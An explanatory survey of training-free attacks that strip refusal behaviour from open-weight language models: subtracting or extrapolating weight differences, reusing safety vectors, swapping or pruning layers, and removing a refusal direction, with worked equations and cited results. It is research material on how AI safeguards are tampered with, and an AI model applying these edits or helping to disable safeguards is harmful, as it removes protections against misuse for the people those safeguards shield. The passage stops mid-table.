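# Removing safety training from open-weight models by editing weights without training

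## What counts as tampering without training?

An open-weight model is an AI language model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what it writes. Anyone can download, run and change it. Developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. But the refusals and the model's other abilities depend on the same weights, so anyone who has the file can try to weaken the refusals and keep the other abilities. The older method is a fine-tuning attack, which trains the model further, usually on harmful questions paired with answers. In a training-free edit, the attacker instead calculates a change to the weights and saves it into the file. The best-known edit of this kind, direction removal, has circulated since 2024, often under the name abliteration.

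Both are forms of tampering. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) define tampering as changing a model's weights or internal activity, rather than attacking it through the prompt. Tamper resistance is how well a model's safeguards survive deliberate changes to its weights.

### Weights, layers and gradients

The weights are arranged in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A computer multiplies a matrix by a vector (a list of numbers) to get another vector. A language model is a long chain of these multiplications, grouped into layers that run one after another. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2024, has 28 layers and takes up about 15 gigabytes, according to the inventory of models in Young (2026), *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* A saved set of a model's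 weights is called a checkpoint.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. That vector then passes through every layer, and in each layer two components work on it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, processes each token's vector by itself. Neither component overwrites what is already there; each adds its output to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the passage through layer *l*, for the token at position *i*, as

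$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

where *x* is the residual stream. (The equations leave out some rescaling steps.) After the last layer the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Because each component only adds to the stream, just a few kinds of matrix can write to it: those that produce the starting vectors, and the output matrices of attention and of the MLP. An attacker who wants to keep some pattern out of the stream therefore knows where to cut.

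A forward pass is one run of the model from input text to output probabilities. It does not change the weights, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can record the residual stream at every layer during the pass.

Training adds a second computation. The trainer chooses a loss, a single number for how far the model's output falls from the wanted output. A backward pass through the layers then yields the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Every weight takes a small step the other way:

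$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

θ stands for all the weights, *L* for the loss and η for the step size. A training run repeats this step over many examples. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore needs a backward pass through the whole model and a target output, while a training-free edit needs neither.

### Where refusal comes from

A model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. Whether and when it refuses depends largely on the training that follows, as Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) note in *Localizing Safety Alignment*.

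*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes the data for that later training as triples of a harmful prompt, a harmful continuation and a safe refusal. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the refusal, while preference optimisation raises it relative to that of the harmful continuation. The dataset can be small. RealSafe-R1-7B, one of the models that Zong and colleagues analysed, got its safety training from about 15,000 examples, roughly 10,000 direct harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which are requests phrased to get past a refusal. A checkpoint that has been through instruction and safety training is called an aligned model. It is also called an undefended model if nobody has applied a further method to make it tamper-resistant.

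Because models learn to refuse after pretraining, an attacker may not need any harmful answers. Pretrained models already contain knowledge relevant to many harmful tasks, as Kuo and colleagues point out, and attackers who fine-tune are often removing a refusal rather than teaching the model anything new. Weakening the refusal may therefore be enough, though this sort of edit cannot supply what the model never learned.

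### Why a developer cannot take weights back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. When the paper was written, people were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

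The developer also can't rely on safeguards around the model. A company that serves a model from its own machines can filter what goes in and out, watch for misuse and close accounts, but someone who runs the weights at home can leave the filter off. Lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights. Even then, Casper and colleagues expect that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the practical aim is to make this difficult. It therefore matters how much work an attack takes and what it requires, and these requirements differ a good deal between attacks.

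### Sorting attacks by what they need

The attacker has every weight and knows the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and matrices. *TwinBreak* (2025), a paper on removing safety training, makes the usual assumptions that the attacker can freely change the weights, has none of the original training data, and changes as little as possible so that the model stays useful. The table sorts attacks by what else they need.

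| What the attack needs | Typical use | Gradients | Example answers | Training-free edit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The published weights alone | Random changes; rounding the numbers more coarsely | None | None | Yes |
| A second published checkpoint | Subtracting one checkpoint from another; swapping layers | None | None | Yes |
| Forward passes on contrast prompts | Direction removal | None | None | Yes |
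| Many trial edits scored by their outputs | Searching for the best version of an edit | None | None | Yes |
| Optimisation of single matrices | Refitting each matrix on its own | Within one matrix only | None | Borderline |
| Full fine-tuning with data | Training on harmful questions and answers | Through the whole model | Usually | No |

An attacker who has only the weights has no information to guide the edits. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) tested jailbreak prompts on copies of two older chat models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, with slightly perturbed weights. The prompts' success was very sensitive to the perturbations, and some altered copies were considerably safer than the original. Rounding the weights to fewer digits, which people do to fit a model on a smaller machine, is another unguided edit. Casper and colleagues list it among the changes known to impair safety.

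Weights can also be edited using the difference between two checkpoints. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of the same model after fine-tuning and called this weight difference a task vector. Others with a model of the same architecture can add or subtract it without any data or training of their own, so the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls such operations training-free. Layer splicing is a cruder method that replaces some layers of one checkpoint with the same layers of another.

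Editing a model with the weight difference between two published checkpoints counts as tampering without training, because the attacker didn't have to train either checkpoint, even though someone else did. In other cases, getting the difference requires training. In one experiment, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a model on toxic comments so that they could subtract the resulting weight difference from the original model and make it less toxic. An attacker who trained a harmful model to get a weight difference would be carrying out a fine-tuning attack with an extra step.

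Direction removal needs no second checkpoint, but it does need a few hundred prompts. The attacker runs the model on two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless, called contrast prompts, and compares the average activity in the residual stream. The direction along which the two averages differ most is the refusal direction, and the attacker edits the weights so that they no longer write along it. Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each kind to compute candidate directions and another 32 of each to choose among them, 320 in all. Young used 400 of each kind to estimate the directions. The phrase "no training data" can mislead, since the method still uses these prompts. It means that there are no answers to learn from, so nobody has to write, find or generate harmful replies.

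The choice among candidates already involves some trial and error, and later work uses much more. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants of a single-layer edit on one model and counted a harmful request as answered if any variant answered it. Young gave each method 100 trial edits per model, scoring each trial by how often the edited model still refused and how much its output on harmless prompts differed from the original model's. A search guided by scores still meets the definition of tampering without training, although it uses feedback and could be seen as a kind of training, because the feedback comes from the model's own output, the search computes no gradient, and the attacker supplies no answer for the model to imitate.

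Optimisation of single matrices is harder to classify. In arbitrary-rank ablation, the version Young tested, the attacker records one matrix's inputs and outputs on harmful and harmless prompts. A solver then looks for a change to that matrix that preserves its outputs on harmless prompts and moves its outputs on harmful prompts towards them. The solver uses gradients, but only to fit each matrix separately; it doesn't backpropagate through the model's layers or use example answers. Young reasonably treats the method as free of fine-tuning. However, a definition that rules out all gradients would exclude it, and a result obtained this way is weaker evidence about what plain arithmetic can do.

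The attacks at the bottom of the table usually use example answers, but using gradients is enough on its own to put an attack outside the class. Fine-tuning on entirely harmless text can also erode refusals, and *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending open-weight models, cites a method called GRP-Obliteration that removes safety training with one unlabelled prompt. This method uses no example answers and far fewer prompts than direction removal requires, but it still trains the model with gradients, so it is a fine-tuning attack.

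### Why the line runs through gradients

A training-free attack can avoid gradients and still require more runs of the model than fine-tuning. When Che and colleagues counted the work in their own attacks, pruning (deleting the weights that seem to matter least) took 224 forward passes and no backward passes, while their fine-tuning attacks took between one and 16 of each. These counts are only a rough guide to the work involved because the texts differed in length.

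The reason to draw the line at gradients has more to do with defences. Several of the best-known defences are designed to make fine-tuning fail, for instance by simulating fine-tuning attacks while the defender trains the model. An attacker who never takes a gradient step may not face that obstacle. Tests have also tended to focus on fine-tuning. In *TamperBench* (2026), a suite for stress-testing models, every attack that changes the weights is some form of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that researchers had not yet studied pruning, checkpoint merging or rounding in an adversarial setting alongside tamper-resistant training.

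Attacks that leave the weights unchanged also fall outside this class. One is what Kuo and colleagues call prefilling, in which someone running a model at home writes the opening words of its reply, such as "Sure, here are some ideas", and the model continues from there. Prefilling needs no gradients or training data, and it can get past a refusal because refusals tend to appear in the first few tokens. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which adds random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt and typically gets a first harmful reply within a minute. When attackers combine such methods with a weight edit, as Kuo and colleagues did, the result can't be attributed to the edit alone.

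For direction removal, the difference between editing the weights and intervening while the model runs is smaller. A program can erase the refusal direction from the residual stream at every step as the model runs, and Arditi and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to editing the weights once. Results for either method therefore apply to both. The permanent edit counts as tampering with weights, and it is also the version an attacker can save as an ordinary checkpoint and share.

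Two questions remain about these edits. The first is how well they work on current models, measured by the attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that the edited model is judged to have fulfilled) and by how much of its ability the model keeps. The second is whether any defence stops them, even when the attacker knows about it and adjusts the edit accordingly.

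## Can safety training be subtracted or swapped out?

Developers often publish a base model alongside the aligned model they made from it. Safety training happened between these two checkpoints, so the difference between their weights includes whatever it changed. An attacker might try to subtract that difference from the aligned model, or to replace parts of the aligned model with the matching parts of the base model. Both edits can be done with arithmetic on the two downloaded files, without any prompts.

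### Moving along the weight difference

With θ again standing for all of a model's weights, the weight difference is

$$d = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

and adding multiples of it to the base model gives a whole family of models:

$$\theta(k) = \theta_{\text{base}} + k\,d$$

The attacker chooses the number *k*. Setting *k* = 1 gives the released model, and *k* = 0 gives the base model. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two checkpoints (interpolation), and values outside that range go beyond them (extrapolation). A *k* above 1 exaggerates the changes from training, and a negative *k* applies those changes to the base model in reverse.

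If a weight was 0.30 before alignment and 0.34 after it, *d* is 0.04. With *k* = 0.5, the weight becomes 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.32. With *k* = −0.5, it becomes 0.28, a value found in neither checkpoint. The method repeats this calculation for every weight in the model, usually with the same *k*. The edited model may not write sensible text, so people who use the method try several values of *k* and keep the one that tests best, as Ilharco and colleagues did.

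Subtracting all of *d* from the aligned model gains the attacker little, because the result is exactly the base model, which the attacker already had to download to compute *d*. The base model has not been trained to refuse requests, but it has not been trained to follow instructions either. If the developer published only the aligned model, the attacker cannot compute *d*. Subtraction is more useful to an attacker who has an undefended copy of a defended model and wants to cancel the defence.

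So an attacker who wants something better than the base model needs either a value of *k* other than 0 or 1, or a different *d* that contains the safety training and little else.

### Why the difference is not just safety

*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) points out that the usual alignment methods train a model to be helpful and harmless at the same time. The ordinary weight difference between a base model and its aligned version therefore encodes both.

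Adding the difference in weights between a chat model and its base model can transfer refusals along with instruction-following. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining the base version of Meta's 13-billion-weight Llama 2 on Traditional Chinese text, then added the difference between Meta's own chat and base models. The resulting model followed instructions and declined inappropriate requests in Chinese, although nobody had trained it to do either in that language. Its average toxicity score on Chinese prompts fell from 0.16 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 graded its answers to 80 ordinary questions at 7.03 out of 10.

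Huang and colleagues also tried half the difference, on a second Chinese version of Llama. The grade for ordinary answers dropped from 7.07 at full strength to 4.61 at half strength. When the model had already received separate instruction training, half strength did not lower the grade (7.89 against 7.86). This suggests that an attacker who lowers *k* loses instruction following unless the model has also learned it elsewhere. The grades measure answer quality and not refusals, so they don't show whether instruction following or refusal weakens first.

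### Safety vectors and the training behind them

To get a difference that is mostly safety, one needs two models that are equally helpful and differ only in how safe they are. Bhardwaj and colleagues made the second model themselves. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, which removes its safety while leaving it about as helpful as before. Then they subtracted:

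$$v = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{harmful}}$$

They used this *v*, a safety vector, to repair several copies of the model that had become less safe after ordinary fine-tuning on material such as code, maths or Hindi instructions. Adding a multiple of *v* restored much of the safety. Averaged over these copies and three existing sets of test questions, the share of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% where the fine-tuning had trained only a small set of added weights, and from 9.2% to 1.5% where it had changed all the weights. They computed *v* once for each kind of fine-tuning and reused it unchanged across all the tasks.

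An attacker could reverse this method and subtract *v*. Subtracting it from the model it came from only reproduces the harmful copy, but subtracting it from other models with the same architecture might be more useful. One person would still have to carry out a fine-tuning attack to make *v*, but others could then reuse it with only arithmetic. How well this would work on another model is a guess, because Bhardwaj and colleagues and the two groups that refined their method tested it only for restoring safety.

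It is also unclear whether such a vector captures only safety. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LSSF* that a safety vector has a second component that suppresses general ability. They made their own vectors in the same way, with 500 harmful examples, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. In one test, they added these vectors to copies of the models fine-tuned to sort Yahoo Answers questions by topic. Adding the whole vector cut the Llama copy's accuracy from 63% to 25%, but the Qwen copy's only from 68% to 63%. When they added only the part of each vector that matters most to the aligned model's activity when it refuses harmful requests, both copies kept their accuracy and refused at least 99% of the harmful test questions.

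Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, found that applying the method of Bhardwaj and colleagues to a model fine-tuned on medical questions raised its rate of unsafe answers from 8.3% to 23.3%. On code, the same method cut the rate from 80.2% to 2.0%. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of separating safety from the reasoning a model uses for its normal tasks. They get a purer vector by using a form of fine-tuning that treats the model's outputs as if they changed linearly with its weights. This vector can also be reused, but making it still requires training.

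If adding a safety vector can make one model less safe and remove most of another's skill, subtracting one will not be dependable either. An attacker can try several models and several multiples of the vector and keep whatever works, but a developer repairing a model needs the method to work on that particular model.

### Going past the base model

The remaining option is to keep the ordinary *d* and choose a negative *k*. The idea is that if training moved the weights in one direction to make the model refuse, moving them the opposite way should make it more likely to comply than the base model.

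The best-known early evidence for this sort of reversal is a 2022 experiment in which Ilharco and colleagues made a model less toxic by subtracting the weight changes a copy had learned from toxic comments. They used GPT-2 Large, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and 57% of the copy's outputs were toxic. The subtraction cut the original model's toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% of a thousand samples. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Adding a random change of the same size did not affect toxicity, so the effect came from the direction of the edit rather than its size. This is good evidence that subtracting a weight difference can reverse a behaviour. But this difference came from training on that behaviour alone, and an attacker with two published checkpoints does not have such a difference. GPT-2 also had no refusals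 to remove.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the attacker's problem because it varied *k* for safety training itself. Most of the work used small transformers trained on an artificial language in three stages: pretraining, instruction training and safety training. Each input combined a task with something to perform it on, and certain combinations counted as unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but harmful with "bomb". In safety training, the model learned to answer unsafe combinations with a single empty token.

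Because the stages were separate, they could take the difference between the instruction-trained model and the safety-trained one, so their *k* = 0 is a model that already follows instructions. Raising *k* from 0 to 1 made the model's internal activity differ more between safe and unsafe inputs but barely changed its behaviour on safe inputs. For the weakest of three safety-training methods, raising *k* above 1 made the model harder to jailbreak without worsening its behaviour on safe inputs.

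Jain and colleagues also looked at why, and found that the change safety training made to a weight matrix mostly produced outputs in directions the original matrix could hardly reach. The change also responded strongly to unsafe inputs and barely at all to safe ones. If real models were built like this, an attacker could remove only the refusals by moving *k* back towards 0. This would require the developer to have done safety training as a separate last stage and published the checkpoint from just before it. In their supporting experiments on Llama 2 and Llama 3, Jain and colleagues compared the chat models with the base models rather than with such checkpoints. Their main results also only cover values of *k* from 0 upwards, so they don't show what happens past the starting model.

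*Emulated Disalignment* does go there, with output probabilities in place of weights. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, run the base model and the aligned model side by side on the same text. At each token they combine the two sets of probabilities:

$$\log p_k = \log p_{\text{base}} + k\,(\log p_{\text{aligned}} - \log p_{\text{base}}) + c$$

The constant *c* makes the probabilities add up to 1, and *k* is negative. Zhou, Liu and colleagues write −α where this formula has *k*. Suppose a reply can open only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The base model gives "Sure" 60% and the aligned model gives it 10%. With *k* = −0.5, the combination gives "Sure" about 85%, more than either model gives it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues prove that, for whole replies, the formula gives the same result as fine-tuning the base model to do badly on whatever the aligned model was trained to do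 well. Applying the formula token by token only approximates that result.

For a small enough *d*, editing the weights with a negative *k* would have nearly the same effect. The log-probabilities then change almost linearly as the weights move along *d*, so *k* times the change from base to aligned predicts the output of θ(*k*). Alignment training on a large model may well move the weights too far for this to hold. *Emulated Disalignment* also leaves the weights unchanged, so it is only indirect evidence about editing them.

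The tests covered four pairs of models from 2023. Every model was told to behave maliciously, except the aligned model when it served as the contrast. The figures are the percentage of replies that two automatic classifiers flagged as harmful, averaged over harmful and harmless questions.

| Model pair | Aligned model | Base model | Base model contrasted with itself | Base model contrasted with aligned model |
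|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 32.0 |
| Llama 2 | 2.1 | 21.3 | 28.0 | 37.0 |
| Mistral | 11.1 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 27.0 |
| Alpaca | 9.0 | 27.4 | 47.5 | 57.6 |

The fourth column is a control that replaces the aligned model with the base model given a benign instruction. For three of the four pairs, this alone accounts for a large share of the increase. Safety training added roughly another six to ten points, so the attack does exploit safety training, though less than it appears to in the headline comparison with the base model.

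As *k* became more negative, the rate of harmful replies rose and then fell. Zhou, Liu and colleagues ran a separate experiment on models they had aligned to different degrees. They found that reversing the alignment of a safer model produced a more harmful one, up to a point. With the most strongly aligned models, the attack began to fail and produced replies too short to do much harm.

The method also affects replies to harmless questions. On such questions from one test set, the share of Llama 2's replies that were flagged rose from 5–8% to about 23%. Being nasty to people who ask innocent questions is different from giving competent help with harmful ones, and the classifiers did not check whether the harmful replies would have worked.

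### Does any part of the difference belong to safety alone?

Subtraction can be precise only if safety training occupies its own part of *d*, which an attacker could then remove while keeping the rest. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion weights and did not find one.

Their main tool is the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how much of the matrix each accounts for. They applied it to *d*, one matrix at a time, then fine-tuned each aligned model on maths problems and, separately, on harmful questions with answers. The top directions of *d* mattered to both kinds of training, but if they stood for safety, they should have mattered more to the harmful training. An update confined to those directions improved maths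 performance and increased harmfulness more than one confined to random directions of equal size.

A second experiment mixed the two kinds of data, with one harmful example in five, to test whether a particular part of the resulting update caused the harm. For the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, the full update raised maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale of 1 to 5. Confining the update to the top half of *d*'s directions gave 65% and 1.69. This kept about a third of the maths gain and two-fifths of the added harm, so it did little to separate the two.

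The third comparison is the most relevant to subtraction. Removing alignment (−*d*) and training on harmful answers both make a model less safe. If safety had its own place in the weights, these two changes should overlap there more than either does with maths training. Instead, the largest overlap was between harmful training and maths training. To rule out the effect of general instruction training, Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the comparison with base models that they had fine-tuned only on safe answers, and found the largest overlap between safety training and maths training. They conclude that the strong directions in *d* are the ones along which any training changes a model most.

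This seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues, who found a change that acted almost entirely on unsafe inputs. Their setup, an artificial language with a one-token refusal, may be an easy case, which could partly explain the difference. The two groups also measured different things, and a change in the weights can respond mainly to harmful inputs while still producing output in directions that maths training also uses.

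*LSSF* contradicts Ponkshe and colleagues more openly, since it describes the safety part as isolated from general ability. Its evidence is that the filtered vector restored refusals without affecting accuracy, though most of that accuracy was on sorting texts by topic, an undemanding test of general ability. A difference in method could explain the disagreement. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for safety using the weights, while the *LSSF* filter came from recording the model's activity as it refused 128 harmful requests. Comparing two checkpoints may not be enough to identify which part of their difference is safety, while a modest number of prompts may be. If so, pure weight subtraction would be a poor method for an attacker, and recording activity on prompts would be worth the effort.

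### Swapping layers

Layer splicing fits the same formula, except that each layer has its own *k*, which is either 1 (keep the aligned layer) or 0 (use the base one). It can also swap just the attention or just the MLP matrices within a layer. To use it well, an attacker would have to know which layers to swap.

Zong and colleagues tested the reverse, putting weights from an aligned model into a less safe one to see which weights made it refuse. In their largest test, the safe model was RealSafe-R1-7B and the less safe one was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning model that RealSafe was made from by adding safety training. They picked 100 harmful prompts that the safe model refused and the less safe one answered, and chose 100 harmless prompts in a similar way to check for needless refusals.

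| Weights taken from the safe model | Harmful prompts refused (of 100) | Harmless prompts refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All attention matrices | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP matrices | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| Any one of three groups of five layers | 8 | 0 |
| MLP matrices of layers 8 to 11 only | 13 | 1 |

The first row's model, with safe attention matrices and the counterpart's MLPs, is nearly what an attacker would get by swapping out the safe model's MLPs. It refused only 8 of the 100 prompts. But MLPs hold several times as many weights as attention does in models of this design, so the attacker would have replaced most of the model. That probably also explains part of the gap between the first two rows. Smaller swaps leave more refusals in place, and Zong and colleagues did not measure how well the hybrids did at anything other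 than refusing. An attacker could also just download the counterpart, which is free and refused none of these prompts.

The results also give an attacker little guidance on which layers to swap. Layers 8 to 11 were the most useful single block of MLPs in all six searches that Zong and colleagues ran across two pairs of models. But in the second pair, based on Llama 3.1, that block alone restored at most 2 refusals in 30. On one benchmark, the first half of that model's layers restored 18 of 30 and the second half none, while in the RealSafe pair the two halves did about equally well. The blocks also interact, so an attacker can't add up the effect of each layer and swap out the layers with the largest effects. With six of RealSafe's seven MLP blocks in place, the hybrid refused 64 of the 100 prompts, and adding the seventh lowered that to 61.

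Researchers also use layer swaps to locate other trained behaviours. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied training that stops a model from following misleading hints, by copying blocks of attention weights from the trained model into the original. For two of the four training methods, blocks of earlier layers each carried about half to three-quarters of the effect, and the last layers carried at most 8%. So a trained behaviour can be concentrated enough in some layers that swapping them transfers much of it.

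However, no published study appears to have tested layer splicing as an attack on safety training, by swapping base layers into an aligned model to remove its refusals and then measuring both its harmful answers and its remaining ability. Few studies have directly tested a negative *k* on the weights of a modern chat model either. This lack of testing is not evidence that models resist these attacks.

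### Deleting the weights that matter to refusal

Pruning studies delete weights, instead of swapping them, to find which ones a model's safety depends on. The main one, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), used the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights. It gave every weight two scores, one for how much it mattered to refusing harmful requests and one for how much it mattered to ordinary answers.

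One of their scores, SNIP, estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were set to zero. For the weight in row *i* and column *j* of a matrix *W* it is

$$I_{ij} = \left| W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

averaged over many examples. This takes a gradient, and so a backward pass, although no weight moves during the scoring. Another score, Wanda, multiplies the size of the weight by the size of the inputs it usually receives, and forward passes are enough for that.

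Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores lowered the 7-billion-weight model's average accuracy on six standard tests from 58% to about 35%, because many of those weights also mattered for other tasks. Deleting only the weights that ranked high for safety but not for ordinary answers brought the attack success rate close to 100% while accuracy stayed above 50%. This removed fewer than 3% of the weights.

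Wei and colleagues did the same with directions instead of single weights. They recorded each matrix's outputs during refusals and during ordinary answers, used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in each set of outputs, and removed the safety directions that did not overlap with the ordinary ones. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions per matrix, about 2.5%, was enough to make the model answer harmful requests. In one case, it answered 71% of them under normal use and more than 90% when the edit was combined with other attacks, while its accuracy was still 58%.

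Only the 2.5% result is evidence about attacks without gradients, though people often quote it together with the 3% result, which depends on SNIP, a gradient-based method. The directions in the 2.5% result were found using only forward passes, so removing them is close to a training-free edit. The method needs several hundred harmful requests with the model's own refusals, and a set of ordinary questions with answers. None of that is harmful text, and the model does not learn to imitate any of it.

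These figures have limitations. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked the usual phrases of refusal, so nonsense also counted as success. They studied only one family of models, from 2023. Although editing a small region is enough to break refusal, some of the model's safety may also be stored elsewhere. Wei and colleagues tested freezing the weights that mattered most to safety and then fine-tuning the rest on 100 harmless examples. Even with two-thirds of all weights frozen, the model answered 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when none were frozen.

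The studies of swapping and deleting agree about the MLPs. Wei and colleagues found that safety and ordinary ability overlap less in the MLPs than in attention, and Zong and colleagues found that most of the refusals they could move were in the MLPs. Wei and colleagues' deletions were precise because they compared activity on harmful requests with activity on ordinary ones. Two checkpoints don't contain that information, but anyone who can run the model can record it.

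## How does removing a refusal direction work?

To remove a refusal direction, an attacker records the model's activity on contrast prompts and uses the recording to edit the model's weights. Arditi and colleagues described the method in 2024. Later variants mostly change how the attacker estimates the direction or how many directions the edit removes.

### From prompts to a direction

A chat model receives each request inside a template, and a few template tokens come between the end of the request and the start of the reply. Arditi and colleagues recorded the residual stream at these tokens, where the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer. For each layer *l* and token position *i*, they averaged the recorded vectors over the harmful prompts to get μ, and over the harmless prompts to get ν. Then they subtracted:

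$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Averaging evens out whatever varies from prompt to prompt, such as wording and length. The difference between the two averages keeps what the harmful prompts share and the harmless ones lack.

Every combination of layer and position gives a candidate, so a model can easily have a hundred or more. The researchers tested each one on held-out prompts and chose the candidate whose removal most reduced the probability that the reply opens like a refusal, for example with "I cannot". The candidate also had to make the model refuse harmless requests when added to the stream, and its removal had to barely change the model's predictions on harmless prompts. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers because a direction there may only represent a word such as "I", and blocking that word would not block the decision to refuse.

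The last step is to divide the chosen vector by its length, which keeps its direction and makes its length 1. From here on, *r* is this unit vector.

### From a direction to an edit

To remove *r* from any vector *v*, first measure how far *v* extends along *r*, which is the dot product *r*ᵀ*v*. Then subtract that much of *r*:

$$v' = v - r\,(r^\top v)$$

For a three-dimensional example, let the refusal direction be *r* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Suppose a component writes *v* = (1, 2, 3) to the residual stream.

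- The dot product is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 2.2.
- The part of *v* along *r* is 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.32, 1.76, 0).
- Subtracting it leaves *v*′ = (−0.32, 0.24, 3).

The new vector has no component along *r*, since 0.6 × (−0.32) + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0. Its third coordinate hasn't changed, because *r*'s third coordinate is 0. The first two coordinates have changed, but they still contain anything they encoded at right angles to *r*.

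The weight edit applies the same subtraction to a whole matrix. Each column of an output matrix *W* is the vector that the component writes for one unit of one of its inputs. Removing *r* from every column gives

$$W' = W - r\,(r^\top W)$$

The edited matrix's output is always a combination of its columns, and no column has a component along *r*, so the output has none either. The attacker makes this change to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the one that supplies the starting vectors. If attention or the MLP also adds fixed vectors (biases), the attacker removes their components along *r* too. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the edit leaves 4,095 available.

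### Why this equals filtering at run time

Erasing the component along *r* after every write while the model runs gives the same result as editing the weights. The residual stream is a sum of writes, and because the erasure is linear, applying it to the sum is equivalent to applying it to each write before adding.

Suppose a second component adds (2, 0, 1) to (1, 2, 3). The stream is then (3, 2, 4), and removing *r* from it gives (0.96, −0.72, 4). Removing *r* from the second vector alone gives (1.28, −0.96, 1). Adding this to the first vector with *r* removed, (−0.32, 0.24, 3), gives the same result.

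Arditi and colleagues prove this equivalence by following the stream one write at a time. If the stream has no component along *r* before a write, then filtering it afterwards changes only what the write added, and *W*′ has already made that change. The attacker also removed this component from the starting vectors, so the argument holds through to the last layer. An incomplete edit is weaker because any matrix the attacker misses can put *r* back into the stream, where every later layer can read it.

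### Evidence that the direction controls refusal

A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts might accompany refusal without causing it. To test this, Arditi and colleagues experimented on 13 chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. They removed the direction while the models answered 100 harmful requests, and added it while the models answered 100 harmless ones. They scored each reply in two ways, by checking for stock refusal phrases and by using a classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, to judge whether the content was unsafe.

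Removal sharply reduced refusals across the 13 models. Llama 3 8B refused 95% of the harmful requests before the edit and 1% after it, and the share of replies that the classifier labeled safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The two scores don't always match. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the edited Gemma 7B gave a recipe using baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which would make roughly a bath bomb. A score based only on refusal phrases would count this harmless answer as a successful attack.

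In a comparison test, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 243 harmful requests with harmful answers was somewhat more effective than removing the direction. It brought refusals to zero and the share of safe replies to 8%. But building the set of answers took considerable effort, while direction removal cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights.

A second set of tests used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests. The results depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that chat software places before the user's text. The table gives attack success rates in per cent after the weight edit.

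| Model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
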